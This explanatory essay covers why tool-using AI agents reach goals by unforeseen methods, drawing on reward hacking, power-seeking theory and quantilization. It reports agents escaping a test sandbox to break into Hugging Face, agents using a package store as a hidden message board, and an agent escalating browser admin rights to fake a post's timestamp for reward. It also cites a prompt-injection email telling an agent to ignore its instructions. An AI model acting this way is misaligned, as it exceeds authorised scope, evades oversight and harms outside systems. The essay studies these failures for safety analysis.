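# Why AI Agents with Tools Use Methods Their Designers Did Not Foresee

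## Agents, tools and what makes a method unanticipated

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and reacting to what it observes. Companies use agents to write software, handle paperwork and look for weaknesses in computer systems. Whoever sets the task usually states the result and leaves the steps to the agent. This is the main reason to use an agent, but it also means the agent can reach the result by steps nobody planned.

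In July 2026, AI agents undergoing security exercises at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the exercises. Nobody had told them to attack an outside company. An agent's method is the sequence of actions by which it pursues its goal. This method was unanticipated, meaning that the designers either did not foresee it or foresaw it but wrongly judged it too unlikely to guard against.

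### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when engineers put a program around it, called the harness, which supplies instructions, tools and memory and runs the model repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back. The model can then use the result to try something else. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

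A tool is anything an agent uses to do more than write text, such as a command line, a browser, an email account or a password. The model only writes requests, and the harness carries them out.

The first prompt contains a lot of text that the user didn't type. In Codex, it includes a system prompt (standing instructions that take priority over the user's), a list of the available tools with descriptions, and a message about permissions. That message specifies which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask before running a command. It also describes the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting other systems. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only Codex's own command-line tool, so tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

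Some limits on an agent are written instructions, which work only to the extent that the model follows them, while others are enforced by software. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes settings that let a user mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A blocked action stays blocked whatever the model writes, provided the software has no flaws that let the model get around it.

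The same document gives an example of the loop. A user asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive, read it, and continue. In the older approach, which Liu (2026) calls the workflow paradigm in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, the developer scripts every call to the model and lists every fallback in advance. A scripted system that meets an unlisted problem fails or follows a generic fallback, whereas an agent makes up a new branch on the spot, and the developer learns of it afterwards, if at all.

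It follows that one cannot read an agent's behaviour off the model alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the relevant unit as

$$S = (M, H, E, U),$$

where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment it acts in and $U$ the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The parts vary independently. Better reasoning in $M$ does not change what a tool has permission to do, and somebody can hand a weak model very broad credentials. The harness matters for performance too: Liu cites a demonstration in which an iterative loop around GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, raised its accuracy on a set of coding problems from 48.1% to 95.1%.

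Permission also differs from scope, which covers the systems, people and actions that the person setting the task meant to include. An agent with access to the whole shared drive has permission to open the salary files, but if it was only asked to submit receipts, those files are out of scope. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what users authorised, counts actions beyond that boundary as unauthorised even when they cause no direct harm. This seems right, because otherwise whether an agent had overstepped would depend partly on luck.

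### What "goal-directed" means here

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. The filings press against a card placed in their way, but Romeo climbs a wall or finds a way round it to reach Juliet. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely."

An agent can be defined as goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that it tries other routes to that outcome when one is blocked. This definition is based on behaviour, which anyone with a record of the agent's actions can check, and it leaves open whether the agent has anything like desires.

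Researchers have turned versions of this into measurements. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They compare its actual result with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$GD = \frac{E[R_{\text{actual}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{full use}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

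Here $E[R]$ is the average score. Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, random choices average 15 cm, full use of the model's measured skill would give 18 cm, and the model manages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5. Most of the models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. Several estimated a block's height well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger task. In another test, which is closer to the example of Romeo's wall, the agent is building a tower of 15 blocks when the tower falls down partway through, and the researchers check whether the agent starts again.

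Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an agent in a small grid where a locked door blocked the way to the goal and a key lay elsewhere. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. An observer who saw only those moves might have credited it with a goal of collecting keys. They also note that a system with quite different internal goals could behave exactly as its designers hoped for as long as that was useful to it.

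Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that wanders at random look the same. Even if there is cheese, the mouse's movements do not show whether it wants this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. This is a good objection to inferring an agent's mental states from its behavior. It is a weaker objection to the narrower use here, because a designer can test whether an agent will look for a way around an obstacle by putting one in front of it. But it is still unclear *which* goal the agent is pursuing, and this ambiguity has practical consequences when agents are being trained.

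### Three grades of surprise

Most of the well-documented cases come from training and testing, where a scorer (a program or another model) decides whether the agent passed its task. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which are security exercises where the agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. A scorer may check only that the flag is correct, or may also read the record of the run to see how the agent got it.

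Designers can fail to anticipate a method in different ways, and risk analysts already have a classification of surprises. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes events that nobody knew of, events that other people knew of but the analyst did not, and events that the analyst dismissed as too improbable. A report on the same subject from Offshore Norge, the Norwegian offshore industry's association, describes events people had not thought of, had ignored, or had not considered realistic. An agent's method can likewise be one its designers never imagined, one they imagined but did not guard against, or one they imagined but judged too unlikely.

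OpenAI's tests include an example of the first. The company ran an internal package store, a server from which its agents could install software. In May 2026 agents began using it as a message board, leaving notes for one another. OpenAI's list of risks for its network controls at the time consists of uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network, and does not mention conversation between agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, adds in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the store's makers had not explicitly designed it to keep users' activity separate.

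Cheating on tests belongs in the second grade of unanticipated methods. It is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. OpenAI was writing about reward hacking ten years ago. The company has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen and acknowledges that some still get through. When an agent finds an answer on a public website, the only unanticipated part is that this particular route was available.

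An episode from 27 June is closest to the third grade. A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a security test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way further into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff knew about the method by then and seem to have underestimated where it could lead.

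The same method can also fall into different grades for different people in one company. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity around 26 May, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. This is Aven's middle type, in which somebody has the knowledge but the person who needs it does not. Aven separates the types because each needs different countermeasures, and the same applies to agents' methods. Nobody can write a rule against a method they have never imagined, so protection against such methods has to come from limits that hold whatever the agent tries. If a colleague already knows of the method, telling the right person might be enough.

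### Error, misuse and hijacking

A method is unanticipated if it serves the assigned goal, it works or plausibly could, and nobody asked for it. Other kinds of harm from agents lack at least one of these features.

A plain error does not serve the user's goal. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a failure that Microsoft's security testers identified, in which an agent asked to "get rid of" one record deletes the entire database table. The agent misread the request, and its action does not achieve what the user wanted.

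In misuse, a person intends the harm. A criminal who uses agents to break into a company's network gets the result he asked for, however inventive their methods. The main distinction in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their operators, is between operators who intend harm and those who do not.

A hijacked agent pursues someone else's goal instead of its user's. NIST, the US standards agency, defines hijacking as an attack in which someone plants malicious instructions in data that the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is searching a user's inbox and finds an email telling it to ignore its instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger.

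Published taxonomies tend to group unanticipated methods with errors. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, attributes harmful behaviour that occurs without an attacker to "internal limitations", such as faulty reasoning. That explanation fits the deleted table, but it fits poorly when the agent understood the request, reasoned well and found a method its designers had missed. The difference affects which remedies are likely to help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats mistakes as a separate category and expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce them drastically. Greater skill should also reduce misreadings, but there is no obvious reason for it to reduce the number of clever methods an agent can find.

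The distinctions are not always clear. OpenAI lists messages between agents that led the recipients to deviate from their goal as one of the causes of the July incident. That looks a lot like hijacking, except that no attacker planted the instructions.

### A post that had to show a set time

A low-stakes training case in OpenAI's report shows how an unanticipated method develops. OpenAI describes the steps, but the designers' assumptions are inferred from the set-up.

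The agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site so that, after saving, its "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. Whoever wrote the task presumably assumed that the site let users set this time, but it did not. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The company therefore knew that some tasks would be broken, but may not have known that this was one of them.

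A human tester who found no such function would probably report the fault. The set-up makes sense only if the agent would do the same, or would fail and score nothing. Instead, the agent began a broad search of its surroundings. This fits the working definition of goal-directed behaviour, because the agent looked for another route when the first was blocked.

The agent then discovered that its browser was running with administrator rights over the machine. The designers had supplied the browser for viewing and filling in pages, and they must have assumed an agent would use it for that. They may not have seen the excess rights as much of a danger. OpenAI describes its general approach as giving agents a usable computer while controlling the network boundary separately. Under that approach, designers guard the boundary around the sandbox and give less attention to what an agent can do to the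 machine inside it.

The agent used those rights to widen its own access, reached the running software it needed, and changed the time on the post. The post now met the instruction, and the agent received a positive reward. The people who built the scorer had made the last assumption, that a post showing the right time had got it by acceptable means. Because training strengthens whatever earns reward, the agent became more likely to look for such openings again.

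The grade of surprise here depends on how one describes the method. OpenAI had long known about agents cheating when their tasks are broken, but very likely nobody had pictured an agent using its browser's administrator rights to rewrite the time on a post. Designers can foresee a type of method without foreseeing any instance of it. The ambiguity that Rajcic and Søgaard describe also applies here, since the agent's actions fit the goal of making the post show a certain time and the goal of satisfying the scorer equally well.

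The agent's action was out of scope, even though it harmed nobody, because a person who asks for a post with a certain time on it does not normally mean that the agent may take control of the machine to produce it. The designers assumed this limit but neither stated nor enforced it, and administrator rights were available on the machine for the agent to find. In the agent's defense, it produced the outcome it was instructed to produce. OpenAI grants that finding hidden shortcuts can be exactly what one wants from an intelligent agent, which makes the boundary difficult to draw in training.

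## Why searching for a plan turns up methods nobody listed

The agent that rewrote the time on a post may simply have been lucky to find a browser with too many rights. But an older argument implies that any capable system looking for a way to reach a stated goal will sometimes make finds like this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed much of it before language-model agents existed. If a plan is a method that the agent is considering but has not yet carried out, the argument has three premises:

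1. The agent chooses among plans by how likely each one is to achieve the stated goal.
2. The possible plans far outnumber the plans that the designers reviewed.
3. The stated goal leaves out much of what the designers care about.

If all three hold, the agent will sometimes choose a plan that its designers never reviewed and that damages something they left out of the goal.

Nothing in the premises fixes how often this happens, but there is a reason to expect more than the odd accident. Write $S(p)$ for the chance that plan $p$ succeeds. The acceptable plans are a subset of all plans, so

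$$\max_{p \,\in\, \text{all plans}} S(p) \;\ge\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{acceptable plans}} S(p).$$

Asking for permission, paying for things and leaving other people's systems alone all take effort or close off options, so a plan that skips them will often do better. However, people have arranged much of the world so that the acceptable plan is also the best one. For example, buying a train ticket is usually the easiest way to get one. Skipping these steps is most likely to help where the acceptable route is very slow or missing, as it was on the social media site.

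### Counting plans

An agent that has 10 tools and uses one at each of 5 steps can follow $10^5 = 100{,}000$ sequences. If the designers add an eleventh tool, they create 61,051 new sequences, for a total of $11^5 = 161{,}051$. With the original 10 tools, taking 10 steps instead of 5 allows 10 billion sequences. These figures are too low because they count each tool as a single option, whereas a command line accepts any text the agent writes.

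Most of the sequences are useless. For example, a plan that sends an email before looking up the address will fail, so no designer needs to review it. If only one sequence in 10,000 achieves the goal, 10 plans work with ten tools, and adding an eleventh tool that is roughly as useful as the others raises that to about 16. A designer who thought of three has missed most of them. The high failure rate doesn't help her, because an agent that selects for success also discards the 99,990 sequences that fail. The agent doesn't have to go through them one by one, just as a good chess player doesn't consider every legal move.

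A designer can reasonably review kinds of plan instead of individual plans, which is how permission settings usually work. A rule that every payment needs approval, for example, covers thousands of sequences at once. But safety then depends on defining the kinds correctly, which is hard in what Yudkowsky's circle calls a rich domain. The reference article *Rich domain* defines this as a setting where people cannot search through all the best strategies and do not know its mechanics well enough to rule out an outcome with certainty. Its examples range from tic-tac-toe, as a purely logical game, to the internet and the real world, so an agent with a browser works at the rich end.

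### What the goal leaves out

Yudkowsky calls the basic failure an unforeseen maximum. In Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry on a website that explained problems in AI alignment, a programmer wants to give an AI a goal $U$ and also has her own standard of what is good, $V$. She goes through the options she can think of, $\Pi_N$, and finds that $\pi_1$ scores highest on $U$. Since $\pi_1$ is also good by $V$, she concludes that an AI pursuing $U$ will do good things. But the AI searches a larger set, $\Pi_M$, which contains an option $\pi_0$ that never occurred to her. The trouble comes when

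$$E[U \mid \pi_0] > E[U \mid \pi_1] \quad \text{while} \quad E[V \mid \pi_0] \ll E[V \mid \pi_1],$$

that is, when the AI expects $\pi_0$ to do better on the goal and it is far worse by her standard. She made no mistake about the options she considered.

The article's example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an AI should seek gains in how well it can compress what it perceives. He expected such an AI to do science and make art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would do better to build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Data that had looked like noise would then compress to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat this forever. According to Arbital, people overlook such options because they search for plans that are normal and attractive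 to *them*, and a weird, worthless plan is neither. This is a plausible guess about psychology, which the article supports with anecdotes.

A stronger claim about which plans the designer will miss, called edge instantiation, is that the highest-scoring plan tends to lie at an extreme. It appears in LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, an article Yudkowsky last edited in 2016 for a wiki on AI and rationality. An early proposal was to have AIs make people smile. Yudkowsky answered that the largest possible number of smiles would be microscopic smiley faces covering everything within reach. This extreme follows from the maximising, whereas one would expect a merely ambiguous instruction to be misread at random. The article credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. Maximising the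 number of smiles, for example, makes each smile as small as possible. Similarly, an agent that looks only for the cheapest flight may well choose one with two overnight connections, because cheaper tickets tend to involve worse journeys.

These thought experiments assume that designers write the goal as a formula, and the third premise is most out of date on this point. People now give agents goals in ordinary English, and language models are trained on enough writing about travel to predict that nobody wants to spend two nights in airports, so they can fill in much of what the user leaves out. The premise holds up better for the scorers that developers use in training, since a scorer that checks only the time on a post gives the same score whatever method the agent used.

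### Forbidding the best plan

When designers forbid a bad plan, an AI may switch to a similar one that the rule doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of programmers who have built an AI to make people happy and notice that it is planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty for that, and after its next improvement the AI plans to use cocaine. They penalise every psychoactive drug it might administer, and it considers building a separate machine to administer the drugs, then paying humans to do it, then running an advertising campaign. Each new plan makes roughly the smallest change that gets round the latest rule. Arbital notes that businesses often do the same when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, switching to a similar one that barely complies.

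The effect can occur in routine work and doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose an agent has to get a one-night hotel charge approved in full, but the charge is above the company's nightly cap. The success rates in this example are invented.

| Plan | Chance of full approval | Acceptable to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the charge into two claims, each under the cap | 95% | No |
| Enter part of the charge as meals | 93% | No |
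| Enter the one-night stay as two nights | 90% | No |
| Ask the manager for an exception | 70% | Yes |
| Submit the charge unchanged, with an explanation | 20% | Yes |

An agent that ranks plans by the middle column splits the charge. If the company forbids splitting, the agent enters part of the charge as meals, and its chance of success falls by only two percentage points. If the company forbids that too, the agent enters one night as two. If a third rule forbids that, the agent goes to the manager, but only because the table has just five rows. In a real expense system, there would probably be other dishonest variants with chances of success between 70% and 90%.

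The company has better options than adding rules one at a time. A single rule that every entry must describe the charge truthfully removes the first three plans together. The company could also improve its exceptions process until asking the manager works 96% of the time, so that cheating no longer gives the agent an advantage. Arbital's example of "poisonous" gives a reason to doubt broad rules. It is a single word to a person, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary that a few labelled examples will not convey. Language models have since learned a great deal about how people use such words, so a broad rule is now more likely to cover the cases its author had in mind. But an agent that understands the rule still may not put it ahead of success.

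Arbital also gives three conditions under which the problem should arise. First, the agent must be choosing actions for their consequences, or running some other search that can land on a similar plan when the first is unavailable. Second, the domain must be rich. A designer who bans the centre square in tic-tac-toe can check that no other square plays the same role, but one who bans a financial trick can't check every substitute. Third, the designer must lack a complete test of what counts as good. Chess has such a test for winning, so chess programmers did not have to keep patching their definition of a win.

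Arbital's preferred remedy is to let the agent act only within categories of plan that people have approved, instead of allowing every plan except those on a banned list. But this makes the agent less able to deal with problems its designers didn't expect.

### When a score can be hacked

Researchers later put the worry about omitted values into a form they could prove things about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy, the imperfect score that the system actually optimises. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy score. Given a set of available policies, the pair is *hackable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

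$$\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi) > J(\pi').$$

In words, a system could switch from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, improve its score and make the real result worse.

The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by trial and error. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players. Here $\pi$ is finishing the race and $\pi'$ is circling in the lagoon. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, a reward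 for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and notes that such rewards can change which strategy is best.

A proxy can leave things out without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the score leaves fewer rooms clean. But if it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

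Their main theorem is that such safe omissions disappear when a system may use any policy, including ones that choose at random with any probabilities. The proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant across all policies. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible doesn't change this. With a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. This is a mathematical reason to prefer approved lists, although the right proxy for a given list still has to be found.

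The theorem is less worrying than it first appears. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition also counts harmless cases. An agent learning to wash dishes would score badly if it solved climate change instead. This technically makes the dishwashing score hackable, but no training run is going to produce that policy.

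*Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes up this complaint and starts from a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is then hackable if maximising it leaves people worse off than the reference policy did:

$$J(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The boat still fails this test if the reference is an ordinary human player, since a human would normally finish the race. Researchers also apply the idea to single actions. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts a behaviour as reward hacking if it raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

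### Whether language models search at all

The premise most open to challenge is that the agent chooses among plans by expected success. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this early on in a comment under Arbital's article on unblocked strategies. He agreed that a system built to maximise an explicit goal, with penalties added, looked doomed, so he did not expect people to build one. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, once specified in enough detail, would also maximise something.

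Christiano was largely right about how people would build agents. Nobody writes a utility function into Codex. A language model produces its plan a piece at a time, drawing on patterns in text that people wrote. It may consider only a handful of options, and it does not rank 100,000 sequences. Training on human text should also favour methods that people commonly use and describe. OpenAI's researchers proposed a similar fix for the boat, which was to train it on human demonstrations, since the vast majority of humans would try to finish the course.

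For this reason, agents do not find the best of all possible plans, and most of what they do is ordinary. But they can still end up searching for plans in several ways.

The search can happen outside the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the same mathematics to describe optimising a proxy by changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. A misleading instruction that gets into a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers without any change to the model. Selection can be as simple as best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws $N$ answers and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) points out that this is vulnerable to reward hacking if the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers, because a larger $N$ brings in more untypical ones. *Reinforcement Learning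 from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a scorer has to be reliable on the answers that optimisation leads to, which may be very different from the examples its makers checked.

The agent's loop is also a narrow search. Each failed step rules out an option, so an agent that keeps going will work through the familiar methods and then try less familiar ones.

Designers can also be unfamiliar with a method that other people know well. Models learn from text that includes security research, forum posts about workarounds and accounts of fraud. Using a browser's excess permissions is a fairly ordinary idea to a security tester, but somebody writing a task about a social media post might not think of it.

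A weak search can also cause trouble. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in gridworlds, small simulated grids in which the agent sees one score and the researchers keep a second, hidden score for safety. The agents settled into strategies that earned reward early on and never discovered the safe ones. They explored too little, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky describes, but the gap between the visible and hidden scores still widened.

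The first premise is therefore best read as a matter of degree. It applies to an agent to the extent that training, selection or repeated attempts favour whatever succeeds. Experiments are needed to find out how strongly training does this.

### Searching less hard

If the trouble comes from searching too hard for the best plan, the agent could instead satisfice, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. *Edge instantiation* describes two versions of satisficing and finds fault with both.

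One version changes the goal so that an agent filling a cauldron scores 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Adding more water doesn't raise the score, but the agent still maximises the *probability* of scoring 1. If four buckets give a 99.9% chance and a swarm of helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron gives 99.99%, the agent builds the swarm.

The other version changes how the agent chooses, so that it accepts any plan above a threshold. The agent no longer needs the swarm, but it has no reason to avoid it. With a threshold of 65% in the hotel example, four of the five plans qualify, and three of those are dishonest. The agent picks whichever qualifying plan it happens to consider first, and that may depend on another part of the system that is itself maximising something. A satisficer might also find that the easiest adequate plan is to build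 a maximiser to do the task.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise compromise called quantilization. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer starts with a base distribution of actions, for example how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected success and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighted by the base distribution. With $q = 1$ it imitates people, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches a maximiser limited to things people might do.

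Suppose that, of 100 employees with the hotel charge, 60 would submit it with an explanation, 36 would ask the manager, 2 would split it, 1 would enter part of it as meals and 1 would claim two nights. The results follow from the success rates in the earlier table:

| Selection rule | Chance of full approval | Chance of a dishonest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the employees ($q = 1$) | 41% | 4% |
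| Pick from the top half ($q = 0.5$) | 62% | 8% |
| Pick from the top tenth ($q = 0.1$) | 79% | 40% |
| Always pick the likeliest to succeed | 95% | 100% |

The dishonest share doubles at $q = 0.5$ and rises tenfold at $q = 0.1$. It can't rise faster than that, because a quantilizer's probability of taking action $a$, written $Q_q(a)$, obeys

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q},$$

where $D(a)$ is the probability under the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the harm from imitation, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. If people would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ causes it at most once in 100,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves more of the stated goal. Best-of-N sampling obeys a similar bound, with $N$ in place of $1/q$, although the base distribution is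 then the model's own behaviour, and training may already have moved that away from what people do.

Because the guarantee depends on the base distribution, it works well against bizarre disasters that people almost never cause but badly against fairly common misconduct. In the hotel example, 2% of employees split the charge, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.02$ always splits it.

Quantilization's guarantee also depends on what the goal omits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee is best when an action can be much worse than its score suggests but not much better. If the omitted factors can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilization on three simple control tasks and games with misleading scores. In one, a pinball game, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between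 two bumpers. Quantilizers beat agents trained to maximise the score in all three. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better in one task, and only at the strictest setting. They did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. These results are much weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

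Repetition is the most awkward problem for agents. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The increases in probability multiply across steps, so an agent that picks from the top tenth at each of 5 steps can make a particular sequence up to 100,000 ($10^5$) times more likely than under the base distribution, and the bound then offers almost no protection. Quantilizing once over whole plans limits the factor to 10, but the designer then needs to know how likely a person would be to carry out each complete plan, and nobody has that distribution for a task that takes hundreds of tool calls.

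## Whether most goals lead agents to seek access and resources

The plan-search argument gives a reason to expect plans that designers never reviewed, but it doesn't predict what those plans will contain. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts some of what they will contain. An instrumental goal is something, such as money, access or information, that an agent seeks because it helps with a further goal. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, because a few things help with almost any goal. If the thesis is right, designers can foresee part of an agent's plan even if they haven't thought of the whole plan.

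In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so giving a system a harmless goal is not enough to make it harmless. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The convergent goals he listed are staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, and acquiring better technology and more resources. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses imply that an observer can predict some of what a very capable agent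 will do without knowing its final goal.

### Useful things and things agents seek

Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents will probably pursue them. Two philosophers dispute this inference. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try because the wealth isn't worth the time and he might fail. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The time and risk that deter Gallow shrink as agents get faster and better equipped, and an agent has competing values like Thorstad's only if its developers manage to instil them.

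Thorstad separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would make many agents more likely to achieve their final goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many agents will probably pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many agents will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Most of the philosophical dispute concerns Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. But Goal Pursuit, if true, is already a problem for companies that use agents, because an agent that copies a password it wasn't meant to have can do serious damage without trying to take over the world.

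Even Goal Pursuit does not hold for some goals. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own intelligence would only delay the delivery, so doing either would be irrational. Most tasks people give to agents today are like this one, at least until the agent runs into an obstacle.

### The theorem in its simplest case

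Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which lets it choose between outcomes B, C and D. We don't know the agent's goal, so we treat the values it assigns to the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so an agent that always pursues its best outcome goes right with probability 3/4. If there are $n$ outcomes on the right and one on the left, the probability is $n/(n+1)$.

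The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and the highest value goes to A in 6 of them and to an outcome on the right in the other 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version for Markov decision processes. These are models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The proof goes roughly as follows:

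1. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state.
2. The agent's options after a move are all the patterns of future visits to states that it could produce from there.
3. The right-hand move offers at least as many options as the left if swapping the labels of some states turns every left-hand option into a right-hand one. In the example, swapping A and B does this.
4. Take any reward function that makes left strictly better and swap the rewards in the same way. Right is now strictly better.
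5. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so every arrangement of the rewards that favours left has its own partner that favours right. Right therefore wins or ties the count.

The theorem also requires that the agent can reach the states behind each move only by making that move. A single swap shows only that right is the better move at least half the time. The three-to-one result in the example comes from three swaps: A with B, A with C and A with D. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, later proved a version that accounts for several swaps at once.

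Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; E_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent starting in state $s$ can collect under reward function $R$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how much weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose the values in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays forever in the outcome it picks. Then the position after going left has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the fork on the right has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

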